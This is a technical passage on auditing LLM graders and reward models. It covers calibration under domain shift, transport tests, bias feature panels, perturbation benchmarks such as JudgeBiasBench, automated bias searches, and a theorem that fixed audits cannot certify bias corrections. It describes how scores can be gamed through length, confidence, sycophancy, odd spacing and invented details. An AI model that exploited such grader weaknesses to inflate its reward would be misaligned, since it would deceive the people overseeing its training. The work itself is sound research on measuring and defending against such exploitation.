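$$\text{calibration error} \ge |\pi - \mu|.$$

If the map gets the average right in the audited domain, it follows that

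$$\text{calibration error in the new domain} \ge |\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{audit}}| - |\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{audit}}|.$$

If accuracy falls from 70% to 40% while the average score falls only from 0.70 to 0.60, the calibration error in the new domain must be at least 0.20. If the average score also falls to 0.40, the lower bound is zero, and the map may be well or poorly calibrated.

A grader's calibration error can differ widely between two new domains even when the accuracy gap is zero in both. Suppose the grader scores half of the outputs 1/4 and the other half 3/4, and both scores are perfectly calibrated in the audited domain. The first new domain is identical to the audited one. In the second, the relation is reversed, so outputs scored 3/4 are right a quarter of the time and outputs scored 1/4 are right three quarters of the time. Accuracy is 50% in all three domains and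 the scores have the same distribution, so the accuracy gap is zero in both new domains. The calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

Unlabelled outputs from the new domain cannot show whether the audit carries over. Suppose either 1/4 or 3/4 of the new outputs are correct, and nothing in the unlabelled data distinguishes the two cases. Any procedure that uses only this data must give the same estimate of the fraction correct in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them. Without labels, an auditor can avoid this only by assuming something about how the domains are related, as importance weighting does.

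In practice, the measured accuracy gap was a weak predictor of the change in error after recalibration. The correlation between them was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 on the second model's answers. The grader's own error on 16 labelled outputs from the new domain was a better predictor for both models' answers.

### What to do with a few labels

Afrin and Shihab turned their bound into a statistical test that rejects a map when its calibration error must exceed a tolerance. The test rarely rejects a bad map. On artificial populations built from the real records, with a tolerance of 0.10, it caught 13% of the maps that exceeded the tolerance when it had 1,024 labels from the new domain, and none when it had 256. It misses so many because it estimates several averages in both domains and subtracts a safety margin for each. With six maps, 95% confidence and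 1,024 labels in each domain, the margins add up to 0.33. With 16 labels in each domain, they add up to 2.7, so the test cannot reject any map.

Much of this weakness comes from starting with the accuracy gap. The test already uses labels from the new domain, so it could directly compare accuracy with average score there, as in the simpler bound $|\pi - \mu|$. With the same type of cautious margin and the same 1,024 labels, that comparison would subtract only about 0.10. The low power is therefore evidence against basing the test on accuracy gaps, but it is little evidence about other tests that use new labels.

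The labels can also be used to recalibrate the scores. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a single number $T$, which makes the scores more or less extreme. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Afrin and Shihab counted a transfer as harmful if recalibration increased the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label. The table gives the share of harmful transfers among the 448 in their main experiment.

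| Method | Fitted on the audited domain | Fitted on 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The two figures they contrast, 0.34 and 0.09, differ in both the method and the source of the labels. For temperature scaling alone, new labels reduced the harm rate only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the intervals around both figures are wide. New labels helped Platt scaling much more, probably because its two parameters let it fit the quirks of the audited domain more closely.

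The eight graders in the main experiment were small open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, and each domain had only 40 questions, 24 of them for testing. Stronger graders started with better scores, so their scores had more room to get worse. Platt scaling from another domain made scores worse on average for four graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study. With 16 labels from the new domain, Platt scaling improved the scores in both cases.

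Better calibration does not necessarily improve verdicts. At a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling changes no verdicts, and so leaves the false-positive rate the same, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign. Platt scaling can move scores across the threshold. When Afrin and Shihab fitted it on the other domains, the share of outputs accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the decisions became worse overall. Anyone who needs a particular false-positive rate in the new domain has to measure it there.

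### Testing the calibrated score on a new policy

Landesberg and Narayan propose a more direct check, which they call a transport test. The auditor first uses labelled outputs from one policy to learn a function $f$ that converts the grader's score into an expected label. The function may also use other features, such as the length of the response. The auditor then labels a small random sample of a new policy's outputs and averages the true label minus the calibrated score. If the calibration carries over, this average should be zero apart from sampling error:

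$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y - f(S,X)] = 0.$$

The average equals the error in the estimate of the new policy's quality, so interpreting it requires no further assumption. Its absolute value is also the simple lower bound on calibration error.

The test can fail even when both policies answer identical prompts, because a grader's bias acts on the responses. In the earlier example, the new model wrote longer solutions to the same problems, and those that scored 0.80 had an average label of 0.60, so the average of label minus score was −0.20. An auditor who checked only that the prompts had not changed would miss this error. Adding length to $f$ would remove it in this example. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, adding length raised the share of policy pairs in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%.

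Those experiments used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies, with GPT-4.1-nano as the grader and GPT-5's scores as the truth. The calibration was fitted on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the test for the same model with a different seed or system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a policy instructed to give poor and confusing answers, where the average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grader gave these answers the lowest scores of the five policies, but the calibrated scores were still much too high. Because the true scores came from another LLM, the test would not have detected errors that GPT-5 and the grader shared.

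A smaller failure occurred when GPT-4o-mini graded its own code, with unit tests as the truth. Label minus calibrated score averaged −0.065, so the scores were too generous. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. If label minus score has a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin is 0.11 with 50 labels, 0.08 with 100 and about 0.06 with 200, so a test on 50 labels would usually pass a grader with a bias of 0.065. The auditor should therefore report the interval as well as the verdict, and claim that the bias is small only if every value in the interval is small.

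An average error of zero can hide errors that cancel. Suppose half of the outputs have a calibrated score of 0.9 but are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.3 but are right 50% of the time. Both averages are 0.6, so the grader passes. But a developer who keeps only the outputs scored at 0.9 will get 70% accuracy instead of the expected 90%. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that passing is necessary but not sufficient, and suggest repeating the check within ten bands of the score, which requires enough labels in each band.

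In a separate experiment on human preferences, their calibration gave intervals about nine times narrower than those from the fixed audit's error correction. But it was less accurate when the mix of correct and wrong outputs changed, as Lee and colleagues' simulations would suggest. With 30% positive labels in the calibration set and about 51% in the test set, the calibrated estimate was off by 0.14, while the error-corrected estimate stayed within 0.01 of the truth on average.

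### Reusing one calibration for several models

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that measuring the grader's true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$ on one model, then using them to correct the acceptance rates of the others, can make the worse model look better. Developers comparing models may do this because labelling outputs from each one is expensive.

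Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. On biology, Gemma's true lead was 4.8 percentage points. With labels from Qwen alone, the corrected comparison showed Gemma trailing by 33 points when Mistral Large was the grader and by 22 points when Gemma 4 31B was the grader. Both 95% intervals excluded zero.

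Mistral Large's error rates explain the reversal. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it accepted 60% of Qwen's wrong answers and 65% of Gemma's. Overall it accepted 82.6% of Qwen's answers and 69.9% of Gemma's. If the correction uses one pair of error rates for both models, the corrected difference is the difference in acceptance divided by $t - f$, which here is −0.127/0.38, or −0.33. The raw comparison already pointed the wrong way, and the correction made the error more than twice as large.

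The earlier formula for a changed false-positive rate extends to this case. If a new model with accuracy $\theta$ has true rates that differ from the borrowed ones by $\Delta t$ and $\Delta f$, its corrected accuracy is wrong by

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta t + (1-\theta)\,\Delta f}{t-f},$$

where $t$ and $f$ are the borrowed rates. For Gemma on biology, this formula gives an error of about −46 points. The actual estimate was 52 points too low, and sampling error can account for the rest.

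Fiedler suggests checking whether $t - f$ is similar for each model before sharing a calibration. On biology, the values clearly differed, at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. On maths, they were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero. Yet the shared calibration for maths put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models were almost level. Fiedler therefore treats different values as a warning, but doesn't treat similar values as enough to show that sharing is safe.

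The check can also fail when a grader is more lenient towards one model, because $t$ and $f$ can rise together without changing the difference between them. Suppose they go from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.90 and 0.30. The difference is still 0.60, but the corrected accuracy is too high by 0.10/0.60, or 17 points. Comparing the two rates separately is safer.

Labels from each model helped only partly. Prediction-powered inference with these labels came within about a point of the truth on maths. On biology it put the right model ahead, but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when it was actually 4.8. The error correction with separate rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points under Mistral Large, which is too wide to be useful. Because the auditor needs labels from every model to check whether sharing is safe, most of the expected saving disappears, at least until the grader has proved stable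 across several models.

### Newer models and unfamiliar outputs

A grader fine-tuned for the task has learned from particular models' outputs, so it can go out of date when new models appear. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, trained pairwise graders on competition maths, where each pair contained a correct and a wrong solution from the same model. One training set came from older, weaker models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and the other from newer, stronger models, which solved about 45%. They built the graders from three base models, using three training methods.

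All nine graders trained on the weaker models' solutions were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions. Eight of the nine graders trained on strong solutions did worse on the weak ones, so the drop can't be explained entirely by strong solutions being harder to judge. Retraining gives cleaner evidence because the test set stays the same. Graders retrained on strong solutions judged those solutions better in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and lost little accuracy on the weak ones. Brief further training on strong solutions produced most of this gain for two of the three base models.

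Singh and colleagues also tested graders on new responses to training questions and on responses to new questions. Nearly all the graders did worse on the new questions. An audit that reuses training questions will therefore overstate a fine-tuned grader's accuracy, even if every response is new. These results cover pairwise choices in one subject, so they don't show how much the false-positive rate of an accept-or-reject grader would change.

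Safety graders provide a more severe example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with more than 6,000 human labels. Earlier tests had found high agreement with people, but the graders' accuracy often fell close to chance when the outputs differed in source, style and subject from those used to validate them. The human labels covered only outputs that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful. This left out the easy cases, so accuracy on all outputs would probably be higher. Some of the outputs had also been chosen using a grader's scores, so ordinary distribution shift does not explain the whole fall.

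## Measuring several bias features together

In an earlier example, a grader's scores became too generous because a new model wrote longer solutions. Length is a bias feature, a measurable attribute of an output that can change the score without a matching change in quality. An auditor can look for such causes in advance by measuring a stated list of bias features, called a feature panel, on every output. The auditor should analyse the features jointly, because long answers often also differ from short ones in confidence, formatting and agreement with the user.

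### Choosing and measuring the features

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five trained reward models and found that problems with all three persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. They also found biases towards particular models' styles and answers in a particular order. It therefore makes sense to add formatting to every panel, and position and self-preference where they apply.

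Length is the easiest feature to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters to measure length and line breaks to measure paragraphing. Counts of bullet points, headings or exclamation marks are harder to use because they are tied to length. A ten-word answer, for example, cannot contain twenty bullet points. Lamparth and colleagues note that yes-or-no features avoid this problem, so an auditor can record whether an output contains a list.

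Measuring confidence and sycophancy requires judgement about the text. The auditor can ask an LLM how certain an answer sounds, regardless of whether it is correct, and whether it endorses the user's stated view. This LLM should be a different model from the grader under audit. Otherwise, the score and the feature could appear related only because the same misreading affected both. Checking a sample of the ratings by hand is also worthwhile.

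Position matters only when the grader receives several outputs at once. In that case, the auditor shows each pair in both orders and records which output came first. Self-preference means favouring outputs from the grader's own model family, so the feature is whether an output came from that family. If one policy produced every output in the audit set, this feature never varies, and the auditor has to add outputs from another family to estimate its effect.

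### Separating spurious features from real quality

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are held constant. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be the features of an output to prompt $x$, and let $R$ be its true quality. Feature $i$ is spurious on the audit distribution if

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K]$$

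stays the same whatever value $\phi_i$ takes. In other words, among answers to the same prompt that match on every other feature, those with more of this one are no better on average.

An auditor can estimate this by regressing trusted labels on the features. Suppose that, with the other features held constant, 100 extra words raise the grader's estimated probability that an answer is correct by 0.10, while the true share of correct answers rises by only 0.04. Longer answers deserve some extra credit, but the grader gives 0.06 too much. Regressing the score minus the label on the same features gives the 0.06 directly.

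Length is hard to classify because it can reflect real quality as well as bias. A longer answer may be more complete, or the model may have hedged or padded an answer it didn't know. Lamparth and colleagues' definition puts the whole feature in one class and counts length as relevant if quality depends on it at all. A policy that drifts towards longer answers then never counts as exploiting a spurious feature. They call this conservative because it errs towards flagging too few cases of bias substitution. For a certificate, though, missing a bias is more dangerous than wrongly flagging one, so I would report length whichever class it falls into. The auditor can sometimes also split length into parts that differ in value, such as the number of relevant points an answer makes and the number of words it uses for each.

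### Reliance as a joint regression

Reliance is how strongly the grader's score depends on a feature, estimated by regressing the score on all the features at once. Let $\Phi$ be the column of features and $S$ the score, each measured from its average. The reliance vector is

$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Phi S].$$

Its entry $g_i$ is the change in score associated with a one-unit change in feature $i$ when the other features stay the same. The definition applies to any scalar score, from either a prompted grader or a trained reward model. For an accept-or-reject grader, the auditor can use the score before thresholding. The regression doesn't require correctness labels, so it can use thousands of outputs.

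Suppose that a grader scores answers out of 10, and that the panel contains length and confidence, both measured in standard deviations. The grader adds 1 point for each standard deviation of confidence and subtracts 0.6 for each standard deviation of length. In the audit set, the two features have a correlation of 0.6. The covariance between score and length is then −0.6 + 0.6 × 1, or 0, because long answers lose points for their length but gain them back for their confidence. The covariance between score and confidence is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.64. An auditor who looked at each feature separately would conclude that the grader ignores length and has a moderate preference for confidence. The joint regression recovers the real weights:

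$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ 1.0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A policy could therefore raise its score by writing shorter answers that sound just as sure. Measuring each correlation separately can also suggest a bias that the grader doesn't have. If the grader responded only to confidence, its score would still have a covariance of 0.6 with length, and a developer might penalise length to correct for it.

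The joint regression is less precise when features overlap. If two features have correlation $\rho$, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and about 10 at 0.95. For features that nearly duplicate each other, Lamparth and colleagues suggest ridge regression, which shrinks unstable coefficients towards zero. Merging the two features is another option.

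Reliance also depends on the panel and the outputs, so it isn't a fixed property of the grader. If the auditor in the example had left out confidence, the regression would have given length a coefficient of 0. If a grader rewards extra length only up to 300 words, its measured reliance on length will be strong on short answers and zero on 500-word answers. Anyone reporting reliance therefore needs to state the panel and the distribution of outputs.

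### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Best-of-N selection and the form of reinforcement learning described earlier both compare answers to the same prompt. The standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also depends only on differences in reward between such answers, so adding the same bonus to every answer to one prompt leaves the policy unchanged. A regression that pools all the prompts mixes these differences with differences between prompts, which a policy cannot exploit because it doesn't choose its prompts.

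Here are a grader's scores for two answers each to an easy and a hard question:

| Question | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 7 |
| Easy | 200 | 9 |
| Hard | 300 | 6 |
| Hard | 400 | 8 |

The longer answer scores two points more on both questions. Yet the correlation between words and score across all four answers is zero, because the hard question has longer answers and lower scores. The remedy is within-prompt centring, in which the auditor subtracts from each score and each feature its average over the answers to the same prompt before running the regression. Here the centred regression estimates an increase of two points per 100 words.

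Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in a published correction for length bias, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that effect. They applied it to five trained reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models then favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was larger than before the correction. On school maths, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the correlation grew for the four strongest.

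Centring needs several outputs per prompt, but the audit of error rates described earlier uses only one, so the auditor should collect a second set of outputs. This is easy because the second set needs no correctness labels. The auditor should still treat each prompt, with all its answers, as a single case when calculating margins of error. If the grader seems to rely heavily on a feature in the pooled regression but only slightly after centring, differences between prompts probably explain the gap. Centring removes any feature that is constant within each prompt, such as the language of the question.

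### Bounding the error in every group

A regression coefficient averages over outputs, so it can miss a bias that appears only in some combination of features. A score can also be calibrated overall but wrong within groups. In an earlier example, the maths grader's score of 0.8 was too low for short solutions and too high for long ones.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as a miscalibration of this kind. It defines groups by which answer came first, which is longer and which comes from the grader's model family, or by combinations of these attributes. Let $c(X)$ be the grader's confidence that the first answer in comparison $X$ is better, and let $Y$ be 1 if the human preferred that answer and 0 otherwise. The bias in group $G$ is the largest average error in any confidence band $I$:

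$$\max_I \left| \mathbb{E}[Y - c(X) \mid X \in G,\ c(X) \in I] \right|.$$

Multicalibration requires these errors to be small in every group and band at once. CallM, the method in the paper, converts both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent text. It compresses the difference between the embeddings and combines the result with the grader's confidence. An algorithm then uses human labels to search this data for groups in which the confidence is wrong, and corrects it. Users don't have to name the groups in advance.

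If the auditor does name a group, the bound on its error in a band is

$$\frac{\alpha\,\tau_G}{P(X \in G,\ c(X) \in I)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance and $\tau_G$ measures the scale of sampling noise in the group. When all of a group's confidences are close to 0.5 and lie in one band, this works out to $\alpha / (2\sqrt{P(G)})$. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, a group that contains a quarter of the comparisons has an error of at most 0.05. For a group that contains one comparison in 400, the bound is 0.5, which guarantees nothing. Unnamed groups have an extra term in their bound, which grows when the embeddings capture neither the group nor the grader's error in it. The paper proves that no general method can remove this term.

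The experiments used five datasets of pairwise preferences and a grader with 30 billion parameters. They covered position, length and family bias on every dataset except one, which lacked the model names needed to test family bias, for a total of 14 tests. CallM left no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 tests, compared with about five for the unadjusted grader. The median reduction in error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. Adding group names removed the strong evidence in the other two tests. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. CallM also beat methods that used the same labels to fit a single correction for all outputs, so the search for groups probably contributed to the gain.

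"No strong evidence" is a weak standard here because the paper sets the threshold at a p-value of about one in 100,000. On the smallest dataset, with 709 comparisons, position still had a measured error of about 13% after CallM, yet it passed. Some of that error is probably noise, but a dataset this small cannot show that the true error is low.

The guarantee also assumes that future comparisons come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Like the error correction applied separately to short and long responses, it can still hold if the groups become more or less common, but not if the responses within a group change, as when a policy learns to pad its answers. The experiments don't test such changes, because each dataset supplied both the labels for fitting and the comparisons for testing. The labels also record human preferences, not correctness, so if users favour long answers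 regardless of quality, a multicalibrated grader will accurately predict that preference.

### Changing a feature on purpose

Regression uses features as they occur, whereas a perturbation test edits a feature and checks whether the verdict changes. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of such tests for 12 types of bias. They took pairs of answers for which humans had chosen the better one, and changed each pair so that a biased grader would tend to favour the worse answer.

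| Category | Types of bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority, formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | An LLM adds the feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one |
| Context | Majority opinion, apparent second thoughts | The prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer, or a "wait, let me think" remark comes before it |
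| Presentation | Position | The worse answer comes first |
| Identity | Gender, race | The better answer opens with a statement such as "I am a woman" |

Zhou and colleagues illustrate authority bias with a worse answer that cites an invented "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" to support its claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Failing to notice a wrong square root would be an ordinary error rather than a bias, because no irrelevant feature caused it. To separate bias from ordinary error, they take only the pairs that the grader originally judged correctly and report the share on which it switches to the worse answer.

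Averaged over the 12 types, this share was 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini, all 2025 models. It was 42.4% for Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for grading. The share varied widely between biases. For o4-mini it was 30.5% on length but 5.6% on authority, and for Claude it was 22.1% on formatting but 1.7% on concreteness. Seven trained reward models were given only the nine tests that apply to them, and their average shares ranged from 11.4% to 26.6%. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted robustness poorly. Two reward models were both right about 83% of the time, but the edits misled one twice as often as the other.

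These shares overstate the net effect, because verdicts also changed in the other direction. Claude switched from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. Some of the changes in both directions may be run-to-run noise. The net figure can be too low, since biases that push in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor using such a test should therefore report both counts for each bias separately.

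The filtering may also have made the graders look more robust. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recheck the pairs with rewritten answers or added identity statements, and kept only those on which its choice still matched the human one. This removed pairs in which the edit had changed an answer's quality, but it would also have removed pairs on which the edit misled Gemini.

Regression and editing are prone to different errors. A regression coefficient can include the effect of anything that tends to accompany the feature but isn't in the panel. Editing avoids this because the rest of the answer is supposed to stay the same, but the LLM that makes the edits may change other things too, and its text may not resemble what a policy would write. Regression can use a policy's real outputs, and the auditor can repeat it after the policy has trained. If regression shows high reliance on length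 but padding an answer doesn't raise its score, the grader is probably responding to something that accompanies length, such as completeness.

For an accept-or-reject grader, the auditor can take wrong answers that the grader rejects, rewrite them to sound more confident, and count how many it then accepts. Each newly accepted answer is a false positive, which links the perturbation test to the false-positive rate.

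### Searching for biases outside the panel

A panel provides no evidence about features outside it. Lamparth and colleagues say that even a successful test of a correction shows only that no bias substitution occurred within the measured panel. Some biases are unlikely to occur to anyone listing surface features. For example, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that ten open reward models differ along several dimensions of human value. Counting words or bullet points would not detect these differences.

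*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses LLMs to search for such features. One LLM reads sampled responses with their rewards and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Another rewrites responses to create pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in one attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if the reward model scores the versions with it higher on average, but a reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the versions without it. The search keeps the strongest candidates, uses an LLM to generate variations on them, and repeats.

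Wang and colleagues ran the search on a leading open reward model with 8 billion parameters, using prompts on 20 topics. They found 17 candidate biases across seven of the topics, and ten of these passed a stricter test on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. A single pass would have missed it, because the search first tried spelling errors, which lowered the reward, and then repeated words, which lowered it further, before finding that extra spacing raised it. Another candidate was an invented quotation from an official, so they also tested false details in general. Adding such details to answers about made-up events raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but Claude preferred the answers with the added details in only 16% of pairs.

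Biases can also depend on the prompt. Formatting an answer as a list had no clear effect across a broad mix of prompts (0.02 ± 0.14), but it raised the reward by 2.30 points for how-to guides. An auditor should therefore estimate reliance separately for each main type of prompt, even for features already on the panel.

The search finds disagreements between two graders, and Claude isn't always right. One of the ten biases was a preference for suggesting that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice. The search also misses any bias that Claude shares with the audited model, so an auditor with enough trusted labels should use them to check the candidates.

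Rare behaviour is harder to find. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases, the first step of the search found them most reliably if a sizeable share of the samples had the attribute and a sizeable share lacked it. The samples probably won't include a behaviour as rare as the one-in-10,000 error described earlier, although the search may still find it through later variations, as it found triple spacing.

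*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's preferences and uses edited responses to filter them. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six possible biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Training on data built from these biases improved three reward models' results on JudgeBiasBench. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model itself to find responses on which it fails, without a list of attributes. These two methods and Wang and colleagues' search were all developed for trained reward models. The search needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it should also work on a prompted grader, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on one.

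When a search finds a new bias, the auditor can add it to the panel and estimate from fresh outputs how much the grader relies on it. The estimate from the search will tend to be too large, because the search keeps the candidates that happened to look strongest.

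## Why a fixed audit set cannot certify a bias correction under optimisation

An auditor who finds that a grader rewards length for its own sake can subtract that reward from the score. A second audit on the same outputs will then show that the bias has gone, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that such an audit cannot, on its own, show whether a policy optimised against the corrected score will be better than one optimised against the original. Their proof covers any scalar score, so it applies to prompted graders as well as trained reward models.

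### Subtracting one feature from the score

Let $S$ be the grader's score, $\phi_i$ the feature to correct for, and $g_i$ the score's reliance on that feature, estimated on the audit set. The simplest correction is

$$S'(x,y) = S(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

If the grader adds 0.4 points per 100 words, other features being equal, the correction subtracts 0.4 points per 100 words. Repeating the regression on the same outputs then gives exactly zero reliance on length and unchanged reliance on every other feature. The algebra of regression guarantees this result for any grader, so passing this test is no evidence that the correction will help.

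Some published corrections are more elaborate, such as subtracting a fitted curve or removing a direction from a reward model's internal representation. Lamparth and colleagues count any change that reduces the reliance on one feature in the audit set as a single-feature correction, though only the plain subtraction is guaranteed to reduce it to exactly zero.

Optimisation starts from the reference policy, whose outputs may combine features differently from those in the audit set. For instance, models often hedge when they are uncertain, which makes their answers longer. If a developer penalises length, the policy may drop the hedges and sound more confident, even though its answers are no more likely to be correct.

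### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one optimised for the original score and the other for the corrected score. Both start from the same reference policy and have the same KL penalty. The classification depends on the difference in true quality between the two optimal policies and on feature drift, defined here as the difference in a feature's average between them. Drift counts only for spurious features other than the corrected one, which is supposed to change.

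| True quality | No drift in other spurious features | Drift in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because a developer who measures only quality will see the answers improve overall but won't notice if they also become more overconfident. In real data no difference is exactly zero, so the auditor has to set a margin for each difference, usually based on its sampling error. If a feature drifts by more than its margin but the gain in quality is within its own margin, the outcome counts as substitution.

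Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, or because the feature carried real information about quality. To tell these apart, the developer can subtract only a fraction of $g_i\phi_i$ and optimise again. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction does, rescaling the correction won't help.

The outcome can also depend on which audit set the developer used to estimate $g_i$. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a simulated score that falls with length among very short answers and rises with length among longer ones. On an audit set with answers of average length for the reference policy, the estimated reliance on length was +1.0, so the correction penalised length and true quality fell by 0.10. On an audit set of much shorter answers, the estimate was −1.4, so the correction rewarded length and true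 quality rose by 0.14. Both runs used the same score, reference policy and definition of true quality. If a score is an exact weighted sum of the panel's features, the regression finds the same weights on any audit set and this can't happen, but few real graders are that simple.

### Four reference policies with one audit result

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can lead to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, depending on the reference policy. Their impossibility theorem shows that a reference policy exists for each outcome even when the audit distribution, the score, the correction, the true quality of every output, the feature panel, the list of spurious features and the KL coefficient $\beta$ are all fixed. Everything an auditor could compute from the audit distribution is therefore identical in all four cases, including ranking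 accuracy, calibration, reliance and the correlation between score and true quality. Any rule that turns audit results into a verdict must give the same verdict in all four cases, so it will be wrong in some of them.

The theorem assumes the auditor knows true quality perfectly on the audit set, so better labels would not help. More outputs from the same distribution or more features on the panel would not help either. Measuring quality and the features on both optimised policies does show whether the correction holds, as the next section explains.

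An example built from the paper's formulas for normal distributions shows why. Let $\phi_1$ be length, $\phi_2$ confidence and $\phi_3$ true quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The grader's score is

$$S = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3,$$

so it rewards quality but also rewards length and confidence for their own sake. In the audit set the three features are independent standard normal variables. The correction removes $\phi_1$ and leaves $S' = \phi_2 + \phi_3$.

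The correction does well on the audit set. It reduces the correlation between score and length from 0.58 to 0 and raises the correlation between score and true quality from 0.58 to 0.71. The corrected score ranks the better of two random outputs higher 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the original score.

Now consider the reference policy. Its features also have averages of 0 and variances of 1, but they need not be independent. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between length and confidence in its outputs and $\sigma$ the correlation between length and quality, while confidence and quality stay uncorrelated. If a score gives the features weights $c = (c_1, c_2, c_3)$ and the reference policy has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the normal density by $\exp(c \cdot \phi/\beta)$. Completing the square shows that the result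 is another normal distribution with the same covariance, whose averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \Sigma c/\beta.$$

The correction changes $c$ from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). With $\beta$ = 0.5, this changes average confidence by $-2\rho$ and average quality by $-2\sigma$. The table shows both averages for illustrative correlations, first for the policy optimised against the original score, then for the one optimised against the corrected score.

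| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Confidence | True quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 2.0 | Success |
| −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 2.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.6 | +0.3 | 0.8 → 2.0 | 2.6 → 2.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 2.6 → 2.0 | Overcorrection |

When $\rho$ is −0.6, the reference policy's longer answers tend to sound less confident. The original score's reward for length therefore holds confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise from 0.8 to 2.0. When $\sigma$ is +0.3, longer answers tend to be better, so the reward for length was improving quality by accident. The audit set shows neither relation, because its features are independent.

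Two other checks fail to distinguish the four cases in this example. Confirming that the trained policy writes shorter answers doesn't help, because average length falls by exactly 2 in every case. The policies optimised against the corrected score also have the same average confidence and quality. The cases differ only in the policy that optimising against the original score would have produced, so the auditor needs both policies to tell them apart.

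The published proof uses different correlations and cuts off the normal distributions at a large distance to keep scores bounded. The cutoff barely affects the averages. The argument depends on the reference policy being able to link the features in a way that the audit set does not. It does not require normal distributions or a linear score.

### Rankings ignore the scale of the scores

A second problem remains even if the reference policy never changes. Many benchmarks only check whether a grader ranks a better output above a worse one, so doubling every score leaves the result unchanged. But under a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the score divided by $\beta$, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$ and moves the policy further from the reference.

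In the normal example, doubling the original score doubles the average quality of the optimised policy, and more optimisation always improves quality. In experiments with reward models, however, Gao and colleagues found that quality starts to fall after a certain point. Two graders with identical rankings but different scales could therefore lead to one policy that stops short of that point and another that goes past it.

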